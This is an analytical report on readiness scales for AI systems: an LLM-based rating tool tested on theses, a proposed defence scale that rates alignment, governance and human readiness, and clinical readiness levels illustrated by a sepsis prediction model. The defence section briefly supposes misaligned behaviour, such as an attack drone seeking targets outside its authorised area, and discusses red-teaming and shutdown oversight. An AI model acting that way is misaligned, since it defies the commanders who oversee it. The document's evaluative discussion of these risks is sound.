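| The company completes its success criteria | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| The company finishes and verifies the system | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
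| The regulator certifies the system | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

In the first row, better technology would not change the result, because only an agreement with the airline can lift it above 4.

An assessor may impose a cap only if the description explicitly mentions a gap, because a short description can't cover everything and an omission doesn't prove that something is wrong. But this rule gives companies applying for grants a reason to hide gaps. If the company leaves out the sentence about its unsettled rights, the first result rises from 4 to 6, even though the product is the same. Certification works the other way, since a system stays at 7 if its description doesn't mention a certificate.

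### RAIL: eight roles for one language model

RAIL is the classifier that applies this scale automatically. In the version that Vasquez and colleagues tested, a single language model plays eight roles, each with its own instructions. In the first role, the model places the project on the ladder. In six others it looks for gaps, one dimension at a time, and has to quote the sentence that justifies any cap. It performs these seven roles separately, without seeing its other answers. An ordinary computer program then calculates the minimum. Finally, as "chief expert", the model reviews all the answers and proposes a level *v*, which can lower the result but never raise it:

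final level = min(*v*, ℓ*)

The team divided the work because the model made two kinds of mistake in early trials with a single prompt. It invented gaps in dimensions that a description didn't mention, and it let impressive results outweigh a stated problem, such as doubtful rights to the data. Given the caps, a program that calculates a minimum can't make the second mistake.

One model playing eight roles is not equivalent to eight experts, because it has the same training in every role and so probably many of the same blind spots. Technical faults can also raise a project's level but never lower it, because the program uses a cap of 9 when the model's answer about a dimension is unreadable.

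### The test on ten theses

Vasquez and colleagues tried RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses in robotics and computer vision from one Mexican institution. They used Qwen3-32B, a model that runs on a single powerful graphics card. They gave it each thesis's title, abstract and conclusions, along with a summary of the experiments written by another model, Gemini Pro. For comparison, they also gave Qwen3-32B each of three scales in a single prompt.

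| Scale | Method | Mean level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | One prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| AI Watch version of the TRL | One prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Unified AIRL | One prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 |
| Unified AIRL | RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

Using the AI Watch version, the model rated six of the ten theses at TRL 7. One of these described an algorithm that had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real stereo camera. The model's output included the caveat that one object was weak evidence of generality, but the rating was still 7. Student projects are seldom that close to a finished system, so a mean rating of 6.2 is almost certainly too high.

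The team attributes the excess to using a single prompt, which lets a striking result outweigh a reservation. That can't be the whole explanation, because a single prompt with the original TRL scale gave the same thesis a 5, as did RAIL. Most of the excess therefore seems to come from the AI Watch text. One item in its rubric accepts a simulated operational environment at TRL 7, which may have contributed.

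The fairest test of RAIL's design compares the two results for the unified AIRL. They are the same for eight theses, and RAIL's result is one level lower for the other two.

One of those two is a 2023 thesis by Alvarez on detecting tomatoes. The single prompt produced level 5 and no caps. In RAIL's data-quality role, the model found a sentence in Spanish saying that the classes in the real validation set were unbalanced. The resulting cap lowered the thesis to level 4. The team designed RAIL to find stated weaknesses like this one, which the single prompt had missed.

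It is less clear that an unbalanced test deserves a cap of 4. The formula penalizes this flaw as heavily as the lack of a clear right to use the data. An average score on an unbalanced test can mislead, but a researcher can report a separate score for each class. If most of the tomatoes in the greenhouse are ripe, an unbalanced test is also more realistic than a balanced one.

In another case, a cap corrected an unrelated mistake. For a 2024 thesis, Brito had made an image-segmentation model (which outlines objects in pictures) publicly available online. In the first role, Qwen3-32B counted this as an operational prototype and proposed level 7. Vasquez and colleagues consider that debatable, since a public web service isn't a trial with real users. A cap of 4 lowered the level. Without the cap, only the chief expert role could have corrected the mistake, and that role never lowered a level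 in the classifications the team audited.

Much of the formula had no effect in this test because every final level was 3, 4 or 5, below both the cap of 6 and the limit of 7 for regulated fields.

No expert had rated the theses, so the test can't show which set of levels is most accurate. RAIL put nine of the ten at level 4 or 5, and a program that assigned one of those levels at random would have looked almost as plausible. The team used one model with one fixed random seed, so the test also can't show whether RAIL would give a thesis the same level twice. RAIL took about 131 seconds per thesis, compared with 22 seconds for a single prompt. Vasquez and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish accuracy, and they plan a larger collection with expert ratings.

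### Automated ratings with human ratings to compare

Betancourt and colleagues (2025), whose work Vasquez and colleagues summarise, built an earlier assistant that estimates a technology's TRL in conversation with the user. They fine-tuned two language models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5, on about 2,500 examples concerning TRLs. Expert ratings were available for eight real prototypes, and the assistant matched them exactly on four, was one level off on three, and was further off on one.

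This is better evidence than there is for RAIL, but the sample is tiny. Four of the eight estimates matched exactly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 84% for the long-run rate of exact matches. The assistant also estimated ordinary TRLs, which don't require judging the legality or quality of data.

*Cross-Attention Fusion of Scientific Text and Project Metadata* (Qasim, 2026) used a much larger collection of 18,247 projects from NASA, the European Union and the US Department of Energy. Its model combines a project's description with facts such as its funding and duration. It predicted the TRL exactly for 71.8% of projects and to within one level for 89.2%.

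Only NASA's records included a TRL, and Qasim derived the others from project milestones. Two people independently rated 500 of the European projects. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so some of the "correct" answers are doubtful. Qasim reports an average error of 0.82 levels, which fits the other two figures only if the worst 10.8% of predictions were wrong by about six levels on average. At least one of the three figures is probably a mistake.

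Funding and duration were among the strongest influences on the predictions. Such predictions may be good enough for sorting a large database, but they aren't an assessment of evidence, because more funding doesn't in itself make a project more mature.

The closest parallel to RAIL is in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), which surveys large models that can control robots in many tasks and uses a language model to check each one against a long list of criteria for industrial use. An expert separately rated three of the robot models, on 447 criteria in total. The expert and the language model agreed on 96.6% of them, but mainly because so few were fulfilled. The published scores correspond to 24 criteria that both marked as fulfilled, 408 that both marked as unfulfilled and 15 disagreements. A similar test of RAIL, with experts marking the gaps in each dimension, would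 show how often it misses a gap or reports one that doesn't exist.

### When one dimension can make up for another

A minimum rule is right for conditions that a project can't do without. For example, the company needs the right to use an airline's photographs, however accurate its crack detector becomes.

Other dimensions can partly replace each other. If hardly any photographs of cracked blades exist, experienced inspectors may be able to write down rules for recognising a crack. Expert knowledge then makes up for missing data, but a strict minimum still holds the project back for a shortage that it has found a way around. One solution is to take the higher level of the two and apply the minimum to the rest:

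level = min(specification, algorithm, legality, max(data, expert knowledge))

Someone would have to decide for each project which dimensions can replace each other, and a company would have a stake in the decision. The Vienna group's option to skip a dimension is an informal version of the same idea and has the same weakness.

The minimum is also sensitive to mistakes, because a single rating that is wrongly low can lower the result. If each of the six checks independently has a 10% chance of finding a serious gap where there is none, a sound project has a 47% chance of at least one false cap (1 − 0.9⁶). RAIL requires a quotation, which should make such mistakes rarer, but a model can quote a sentence correctly and still give the wrong rating.

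A single number also hides how much work is left. A project with one serious gap and a project with serious gaps in all six dimensions can both be at level 4. In *A holistic framework for assessing the uptake potential of EU-funded security research*, van der Lee, Peters and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the separate ratings alongside an overall one. Their framework, MultiRATE, has seven scales, including one for law, privacy and ethics, and the overall level is a quick summary that readers can check against the separate ratings. They also raise, but don't answer, the question of whether a whole system should drop to a lower TRL when engineers replace one part with a less mature one. MultiRATE is still a concept without published results, but the case for separate ratings doesn't depend on it. If a project rates 4 for legality and 9 on everything else, a manager who sees only an overall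 4 might hire more programmers when the project needs a lawyer.

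## A defence scale that adds alignment, governance and human readiness

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) sets out a scale for national security called the AI Readiness Level. This report calls it the defence AIRL, because the unified AIRL of Vasquez and colleagues has the same name. One weak dimension also limits the overall level on this scale, but some of its dimensions describe the organisation that will use the system.

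Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, applied the same five dimensions to combat systems. Tucker Browne is a US Air Force test pilot who wrote a thesis at the National Intelligence University on assessing military AI. Mark Bailey heads a department there. They cover narrow AI that works under human supervision, such as programs that recognise targets, plan a vehicle's route or predict when a part will fail. They exclude AGI as speculative.

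### The case against ordinary TRLs

Vasquez and colleagues report that the 2024 study included interviews with defence experts, who judged the TRL scale an ineffective measure for AI. Vasquez and colleagues don't state how many experts were interviewed or what their jobs were, so the interviews are weak evidence of how widely people in defence share this view.

Browne and Bailey explain that an AI model can reach TRL 7 with a successful prototype and still fail because of distribution shift. TRLs also don't rate the quality of the data, how well people can understand the model's decisions, or whether operators trust the model too much or too little. A programme could therefore declare an AI component ready after integration tests while serious problems with the algorithm remained.

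A demonstration can mislead people about what an AI system can do. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, took in the X-62A, an experimental jet that can fly under AI control. The AI controlled the jet for only certain parts of the flight. It couldn't take off, set up the dogfight or land, and during the fight the opposing aircraft continuously sent it high-quality information. Kendall said the AI had roughly an even fight with an experienced pilot, and the Air Force announced that nobody had touched the controls during the entire flight. It corrected the announcement after Browne, Harp and colleagues asked about it.

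A prototype of the system had flown in a real aircraft, but not in the operational environment for air combat, because enemies don't transmit their positions. A careless assessor might still have given the system TRL 7, though the ordinary scale, strictly applied, would have ruled that out. The example is therefore better evidence for stricter assessments than for a new scale.

### The five dimensions

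The examples in the last column come from Browne and Bailey or follow closely from their definitions.

| Dimension | What assessors check | A system that would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Whether the system keeps to its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement | An attack drone that looks for targets outside its authorised area |
| Justified confidence | Whether test results are good enough to rely on the system for this mission | A vision program that works in laboratory lighting but fails at dusk |
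| Governance | Who is accountable, who records changes to the model, and how people monitor it and shut it down | A model that the military can't inspect or update because of a poorly written contract |
| Human readiness | Whether operators and commanders know the system's limits and have procedures for using it | A planning tool whose users obey it blindly or ignore it |
| Data readiness | Whether the training and test data cover the conditions of use, and whether new data will be available | A drone trained on summer images and sent on winter missions |

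Some problems fall under more than one dimension. Browne and Bailey discuss hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible but false information, under both alignment and justified confidence. They would hold back a model that hallucinated in 10% of trials. They also mention tests in which a model that looked up documents before answering had a hallucination rate of 0.1%, but they don't say where between those two rates they would set the limit.

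The scale covers explainability under governance and human readiness, not as a separate dimension. Under governance, assessors look for documentation and tools that help to explain a decision. Under human readiness, they check that operators know the system's usual mistakes. This is a practical way to deal with opaque models, because an operator who can't follow a neural network's calculations can still learn that it often confuses two kinds of vehicle in fog.

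### How a threshold lowers the level

In the 2024 framework, a system has to meet minimum standards in all five dimensions before it can move up. This amounts to a minimum rule. If *k*₁ to *k*₅ are the highest levels whose standards the system meets in each dimension, then:

defence AIRL = min(TRL, *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃, *k*₄, *k*₅)

Vasquez and colleagues report that commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 in the case studies. Browne and colleagues describe the systems as hypothetical, so the scores illustrate how the scale works and aren't findings about real products. Vasquez and colleagues don't say which threshold lowered each score, but under the formula a system at TRL 9 can score 1 only if it misses a standard that already applies at level 2.

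The table uses made-up numbers for an invented case in which an intelligence agency buys a commercial chatbot to summarise reports. Each row includes the improvements from the rows above.

| Situation | TRL | Alignment | Confidence | Governance | Human | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency buys the chatbot | 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| It puts someone in charge, logs changes to the model and sets up monitoring | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
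| It trains its analysts to check the summaries | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| It collects representative reports and tests the chatbot on them | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| It tries to provoke forbidden answers and fixes the faults it finds | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Governance causes the chatbot's drop from level 9 to level 1. Once governance is no longer the limit, human readiness is, followed by confidence and data together, and then alignment. The chatbot rises from level 1 to level 3 before anyone tests or changes the software. The unified AIRL would be more lenient because its lowest cap is 4.

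A drop from 9 to 1 also exaggerates the difference between the defence AIRL and ordinary TRLs. A general-purpose model's TRL depends on what it is used for, so without tests on the agency's own reports, the chatbot might be only at TRL 4 or 5 for intelligence work. A fairer comparison would start from that rating instead of 9.

The thresholds also can't rise at the same pace in every dimension. Browne and Bailey note that human readiness tends to come last because operators usually need the actual system, or a very good simulator, to train on. If level 5 required trained operators, many projects would stall there because they had nothing to train them on. Browne and Bailey recommend training key personnel and drafting basic procedures before first deployment, and continuing with the rest during early use.

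### Measuring alignment

Browne and Bailey call alignment "arguably the foremost criterion", but concede that what counts as aligned enough is partly a value judgement and that complete assurance is probably impossible. They suggest that a system could pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints. The testing would include red-teaming, in which experts try to make the system misbehave. Until standard tests exist, expert panels could review the system's design and records of its past behaviour.

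This works best for specific constraints. Testers can check whether a drone ever selects a target inside a no-strike zone. But if a targeting aid makes no forbidden recommendations in 300 randomly chosen scenarios, the 3/*n* limit still allows a violation rate of up to about 1%, or about 20 violations in 2,000 missions. That limit also assumes the scenarios resemble future missions. Red teams deliberately choose unusual cases, which makes them good at finding faults but poor at estimating how often faults will occur.

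The broader part of the definition, that the system should do what its commanders intend even in new situations, is much harder to turn into a threshold. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that misalignment can arise during training without enemy involvement and may worsen as systems become more capable. When one version of a model passes, assessors therefore learn little about whether a more capable successor would.

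*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI developers for replacing traditional safety methods with ill-defined terms, which it says has lowered the safety thresholds for military AI. The defence AIRL is partly open to this objection because Browne and Bailey give no numerical thresholds. However, they want alignment checks in addition to operational tests and legal review. The objection would be much stronger if a programme used a good alignment rating to excuse a poor safety record.

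### Measuring justified confidence

Justified confidence is easier to measure because testers can count false alarms, missed targets and failures. Browne and Bailey want tests in varied and hostile conditions, including tests of the system working with its operators. But the results are difficult to apply to untested conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons including unpredictable outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It adds that the same factors make it harder to generalise from particular tests.

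*Ready, Fire, Aim* describes a program for detecting breast cancer whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% when researchers moved it to another hospital, although they had kept every factor they could think of the same. Conditions would change far more in a war than they did between the two hospitals.

Browne and Bailey accept that an AI system may need thousands of simulated missions, and they expect simulators to make this affordable. But *Ready, Fire, Aim*, which Browne co-wrote, argues that air combat is hard to simulate because the physics of sensors and radio waves is extremely difficult to model, and because a simulation includes only what its designers already know about. Real data are scarce too, since the last two documented US air-to-air kills against crewed fighters were in 1999 and 2017. Simulation could provide justified confidence in a supply-planning program, but on Browne's evidence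 it couldn't yet do so for an autonomous fighter.

Browne and Bailey suggest that engineers could prove mathematically that a weapon will not fire unless its software classifies the target as hostile with more than 99% confidence. Such a proof would show that the weapon obeys the rule, but not that the classification is right. In one experiment described in *Ready, Fire, Aim*, researchers put small stickers on a stop sign, and an image recogniser classified it as a speed limit sign with over 90% confidence.

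The article may be too pessimistic in general. It says Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, which was already doubtful in 2025 and is plainly wrong now. Its evidence about combat data and deliberate deception doesn't depend on that claim.

### Maturity and acceptability in one number

One advantage of a combined number is that a manager under pressure can't easily overlook a level of 1. If the data problems are in a separate report, the same manager may see "TRL 9" and ignore the report.

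The drawback is that maturity and acceptability change for different reasons. Browne and Bailey suggest that a 5% error rate might be tolerable in a program that only makes recommendations, but not in one that controls a lethal weapon. If a unit's trained operators all moved to another base, the level of its system would fall even though the technology was just as mature. Anyone comparing two suppliers would want to assess their technology separately from the buyer's training programme.

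Browne and Bailey's 2025 proposals partly meet this objection, though they don't address it directly. They describe a dashboard with separate figures for each dimension, such as test cases passed, the share of the required data collected and hours of training completed. They also want an independent team to do the rating, because developers tend to be optimistic. Some of the dashboard's figures measure effort more than results. An operator can complete forty hours of training and still fail to notice a wrong answer, so Browne and Bailey's other suggestion, an exercise in which operators have to respond correctly, would be a better test.

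Browne and Bailey also allow exceptions. In an urgent situation, commanders could deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion if they know about the shortfall and have a plan to reduce the risk. Leaders could also knowingly waive the explainability requirement for a high-performing system. In other cases, they say, a low score on alignment or confidence should stop deployment until developers correct it, but they give no rule for deciding when an exception is acceptable. The thresholds therefore work partly as warnings. That may be unavoidable in wartime, when delays can also lead to deaths, but it means that records of waivers would matter as much as the levels.

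### Official guidance up to 2026

No defence body appears to have adopted the defence AIRL. Browne and Bailey suggest starting with pilot programmes and creating an AI review board, similar to the boards that clear aircraft to fly. They state that their views are not official policy.

The Department of Defense has not issued an AI version of the TRL scale in its main guidance either. Its 2023 guidebook on readiness assessment describes other scales for manufacturing, integration, whole systems and sustainment, but none for AI. The 2025 guidebook on AI testing explains how to test datasets, models and complete systems but does not assign levels, and it leaves emerging issues in testing generative AI to later editions. Human readiness is the exception among the five dimensions, because the department adopted a general scale for it in 2025.

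The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has produced several related tools. Its *Pathway to AI Readiness* helps an organisation judge whether it is ready to adopt AI, but doesn't rate particular systems. Its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* describes SHIELD, a risk assessment in which staff write short statements of concern and use them to plan remedies. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out a framework for gathering evidence about AI systems, which CDAO staff developed with outside researchers.

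The official framework closest to the defence AIRL is a "Maturity/Acceptability Model" for language models in CDAO's *AI for Decision Advantage*. Assessors start with a particular use, list the capabilities it requires and judge how much that use depends on each. This avoids giving a general-purpose model one rating for everything. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* also recommends approving models for specific uses instead of certifying them as safe for government in general.

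Minimum levels have a precedent in Pentagon funding. Defense Acquisition (2025), a magazine about military purchasing, reports that an office called OE-I set minimum entry and exit levels for projects under its Transition Maturity Framework and required teams to assess themselves. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) lists five scales in that framework, covering technology, manufacturing, commitment from buyers, requirements, and whether troops are willing and able to adopt the product. A software scale is due to follow, but the packet lists no AI scale and keeps troops' readiness separate from the TRL.

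An official AI scale would have little to base its thresholds on without agreed tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that the department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI. Outside defence, New Lines Institute (2026) has proposed a government working group to consider Autonomy Readiness Levels.

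Recent policy has also made new approval steps less likely. In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, directed CDAO to support seven priority projects, including one to develop new ways of fighting with AI. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to measure how fast these projects deploy AI and to use those measures as the new benchmarks for the department's programmes. He also said that the department would treat barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. The office has to report its deployment speed every month, so it has little incentive to add five thresholds, especially when two of them are hard to define.

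## Readiness levels applied to medical AI

Medicine has no official AI version of the TRL scale, but medical researchers have used unofficial ones to grade about 1,750 studies of AI in intensive care alone. Intensive care units constantly collect measurements from monitors and ventilators, and some of these records are open to researchers, so the field attracts many people who build prediction models.

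Most of this grading is based on the scale that Fleuren, Thoral and colleagues set out in *Machine learning in intensive care medicine* (2020). Three intensive care doctors and an associate professor of machine learning adapted NASA's readiness level definitions for hospitals and revised them until all four agreed.

| Level | Clinical meaning | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers identify a clinical problem that machine learning might solve | A literature review and a research question |
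| 2 | They propose a model and choose the data and outcomes | A detailed project proposal |
| 3–4 | They build the model and test it on data like those it learned from | A study using one hospital's records or a public dataset |
| 5 | They test it on realistic data from a different group of patients | A study using records from other hospitals |
| 6 | The model runs live in a hospital's computer system, but staff don't see its output | An observational study that compares it with normal care |
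| 7 | Staff see the output, and researchers check safety, usability and effects on patients | A "phase 2" study |
| 8 | Researchers compare patients' outcomes with and without the model | A randomised trial or a before-and-after study |
| 9 | The model is part of routine care and meets its specifications | Long-term monitoring, or clinical guidelines that recommend it |

The panel merged levels 3 and 4 after grading a first batch of 20 papers. The more important change is at the top of the scale, where the clinical version of TRL 8 is based on patient outcomes, while NASA's is based on whether the finished system meets its requirements, whatever they are. The panel borrowed the idea from drug development, where researchers use phase 2 trials to check for safety problems and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials to compare the drug with a control group.

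### Three counts of the intensive care literature

Fleuren and colleagues tested the scale on 172 papers from an earlier review, leaving out papers from before 2008 and those about children. In *Moving from bytes to bedside* (2021), van de Sande, van Genderen and colleagues then graded 494 studies of adult patients, found in a search up to 28 July 2020. In *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (2025), Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues continued the search to 10 June 2024 and added 1,263 studies.

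| Level | Fleuren and colleagues | Van de Sande and colleagues | Berkhout and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | 160 (93%) | 441 (89.3%) | 936 (74.1%) |
| 5 | 8 (5%) | 35 (7.1%) | 302 (23.9%) |
| 6 | 2 (1%) | 8 (1.6%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 5 (0.4%) |
| 8 | 2 (1%) | 10 (2.0%) | 15 (1.2%) |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of studies reaching clinical use didn't rise between the two large reviews. The share went from 2.0% to 1.6% counting only studies in which staff could see the model's output (level 7 or above), and from 3.6% to 2.0% counting silent trials (level 6) as well.

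I wouldn't read much into the fall, because the two reviews had different rules for including studies. Berkhout and colleagues excluded models designed for use beyond intensive care. One of the ten trials in the earlier review tested a sepsis alarm in emergency departments and ordinary wards as well as in intensive care, so they would probably have excluded it. The number of studies above level 5 also grew quickly, from 18 in about three decades to 25 in four years, but laboratory work grew faster. Within the newer data, the yearly share above level 5 rose from 1% in 2020 to 3% in 2024, a difference of a handful of studies.

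The share of studies with external validation, however, more than tripled. External validation tests a model in a setting that played no part in its development, and it puts a study at level 5. Public data probably explain some of the increase. Nearly half of the studies that developed a model used MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. A researcher can build a model on MIMIC, test it on a second public collection and reach level 5 without contacting a hospital. Public data are not enough for level 6, which requires access to a hospital's live computer system.

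Readiness also varied with the models' purpose. A third of the studies at level 5 or below covered models that predicted which patients would die, but none of the 25 studies above level 5 did. About half of those 25 covered models that analysed images or video. This is probably because a doctor can check a suspicious area marked on a scan, whereas a 40% risk of death doesn't suggest a treatment.

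Berkhout and colleagues also found 30 studies of generative AI, all using language models, and none had reached a clinical workflow. Their search ended two and a half years ago, so that finding is out of date for hospitals in late 2026.

### What a clinical level leaves out

In the 2021 review, the levels follow from study design. The 441 retrospective studies (those using old records) without external validation are at level 4 or below, and the 35 with it are at level 5. The eight prospective observational studies are at level 6, and the ten clinical trials are at level 8. This makes the grading quick and easy to check, but a level reflects what kind of test researchers ran, not how well the model performed.

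Evidence at the top of the scale often came from fewer people than evidence at the bottom. The median clinical trial had 142 patients, compared with 1,010 for the retrospective studies. One of the ten trials at level 8, which gave doctors a computer's advice on controlling blood pressure after heart surgery, had three patients. Seven of the ten trials reported significant improvements for patients, but van de Sande and colleagues found no information on outcomes for two of the others.

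A higher level doesn't guarantee a sound study either. Berkhout and colleagues checked for bias with PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction models. Only 17% of level 5 studies had a low risk of bias, compared with 9% at lower levels. Overall, there was little clear improvement since the earlier review. The share of studies at high risk fell from 81% to 53%, but the share with too little information to judge rose from 7% to 37%, and the low-risk share stayed at 11 or 12%.

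The reviews also grade papers, not systems. If ten teams each publish a model and one hospital adopts the best, there will be ten papers at level 4 and perhaps none at level 9, because hospitals rarely write papers about software that works as expected. Berkhout and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't follow individual models from one level to the next. The figure of 2% of studies therefore doesn't measure a model's chance of reaching patients.

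### Rival clinical ladders

Other reviewers have used the intensive care scale for different purposes. *Mapping and Summarizing the Research on AI Systems for Automating Medical History* applies it to programs that question patients and decide how urgently they need care. *Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Outcomes From Wearable Data* adjusts it for remote medicine. It also mentions a separate version by Komorowski that has criteria only for levels 3, 4, 6 and 7.

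Some reviewers wrote their own rules for assigning levels, so the same evidence can be given different levels in different reviews. Fleuren and colleagues place running a model in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its output, at level 6. Souei and colleagues, in their review of deep brain stimulation, give shadow mode as an example of level 5. They place routine use in one hospital at level 8 without requiring a comparison of patients' outcomes, but they state explicitly that their levels are independent of scientific quality.

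The ratings of AI for newborns and children vary even more. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* places all 46 of its studies at levels 3 to 5, mostly at 3. *Artificial Intelligence in NICU and PICU*, which covers intensive care for newborns and children, puts most published systems at level 7, close to implementation. The two cover different papers, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The second paper also says that most or all of these systems don't qualify for implementation, and that few or none have had a long trial in a real unit. Under the clinical definitions, such systems would be well below level 7.

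Sayyari, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Technology Readiness Ladder for Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, tried to settle such differences. They found ten eligible studies containing eight frameworks, only two of which covered the whole scale. The frameworks agreed moderately well on a few milestones:

- by level 3, developers know where the data came from
- by level 6, they have tested the model on new patients as the cases arise
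- by level 9, somebody monitors it in real use

The frameworks were weak on cybersecurity, patient-reported outcomes and models that keep changing after release. Sayyari and colleagues then used the Delphi method to combine everything into one ladder with 105 input and 14 output indicators. It is more thorough than the table above, but checking 119 indicators per paper is a lot of work for a reviewer with a thousand papers to grade. The Delphi method also relies on expert agreement, which can't show that a higher level leads to better care. Only four of the ten studies linked readiness to any measurable outcome.

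Grading has also spread to maternal health. Vasquez and colleagues list a protocol by Marquardt and colleagues (2025) for a review of AI aimed at the main causes of maternal death in low- and middle-income countries, including heavy bleeding and high blood pressure. The review covers work from January 2015 to August 2025 and includes reports outside academic journals, which should help identify systems that are in use but missing from the medical literature. The protocol describes the review's method and contains no ratings.

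### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

The intensive care reviews found nothing at level 9, yet hundreds of US hospitals had already installed a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early antibiotics improve the chance of survival. Epic, whose record-keeping software is common in American hospitals, offered the model to its customers, and it calculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The reviews did not include it because they covered published studies of intensive care, and it was a commercial product for the whole hospital.

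Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Hospitals had little independent evidence of the model's performance until Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63.

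At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. About 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It also did little to help patients whom doctors had overlooked, since only 183 of the sepsis cases it flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

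Epic objected that the analysis left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before they switch the model on. This is a fair objection to the choice of threshold, but it doesn't apply to the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Part of the gap may come from when the score is measured. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues tested the model on about 77,000 Michigan hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the entire stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores up to the point where the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they stopped before anyone ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a suspected infection. Doctors' orders were among the model's inputs, so to a large extent it was detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

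The sepsis model also ran into distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted its alerts around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% as the patient population changed, with no change to the software.

Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) also found evidence in the model's favour in a randomised trial of 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department, where the model's alert also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the control group, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital. The trial can't separate the effect of the model from that of the pharmacist, but it suggests that a mediocre predictor can be useful if somebody has planned the response to its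 alerts.

Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, reduced the weight of antibiotic orders in the model, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Four scales, four answers

The ratings below are an interpretation. They apply to the original version of the model, on the evidence available soon after the Michigan study.

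| Scale | Rating | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | 9, or 7 if Epic's stated accuracy is a requirement | Routine use in hundreds of hospitals; the Michigan AUC |
| Clinical levels of Fleuren and colleagues | 8 | The Cleveland trial |
| MLTRL | 4 at a hospital that hasn't tested it | No results on that hospital's own patients |
| Defence AIRL | 4 or lower | Too many missed cases and false alarms to justify confidence |

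On the original scale, the model's level depends on its requirements. If it only has to calculate a score every 15 minutes and display an alert, it is at TRL 9, because it did this in its operational environment for years. If it has to reach Epic's reported accuracy at every site where it is installed, the Michigan result shows that it didn't. TRL 8 requires a system to work over the expected range of conditions, so a strict assessor would lower the model to TRL 7.

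The clinical scale produces the oddest result. The Cleveland trial is level 8 evidence, while the Michigan study, on its own, is level 5 because it is an external validation, and it would have been level 5 whether the AUC had been 0.63 or 0.93. A review that graded both papers would count one at level 8 and one at level 5, and readers could not tell from its table that the level 5 study had an unfavorable result.

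Under MLTRL, a team that adopts an existing model has to test it again for its own purpose. Outsiders can't see Epic's internal reviews, so the rating here applies to a customer's use of the model. A hospital that switched the model on without trying it on its own records still had to do the main task of Level 4. A hospital that had tested it, trained its staff and set up monitoring could have been at Level 9 with the same software. The 2022 overhaul would count as a switchback, probably to Level 4, since a new definition of sepsis changes what the model learns to predict.

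The defence AIRL has no numerical thresholds, so the rating of "4 or lower" assumes that no assessor would pass an alarm that misses two in three cases. Justified confidence determines the rating, but governance is also weak because the model was proprietary and customers had little published evidence about it. Better staff training would help with the false alarms but not with the 1,709 patients who never triggered an alert.

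### Deployment as evidence

Widespread installation is good evidence that software runs reliably and fits into a hospital's systems. It is weaker evidence of accuracy, partly because hospitals got this model from the supplier of their record system, so its wide use mostly reflected how easy it was to adopt.

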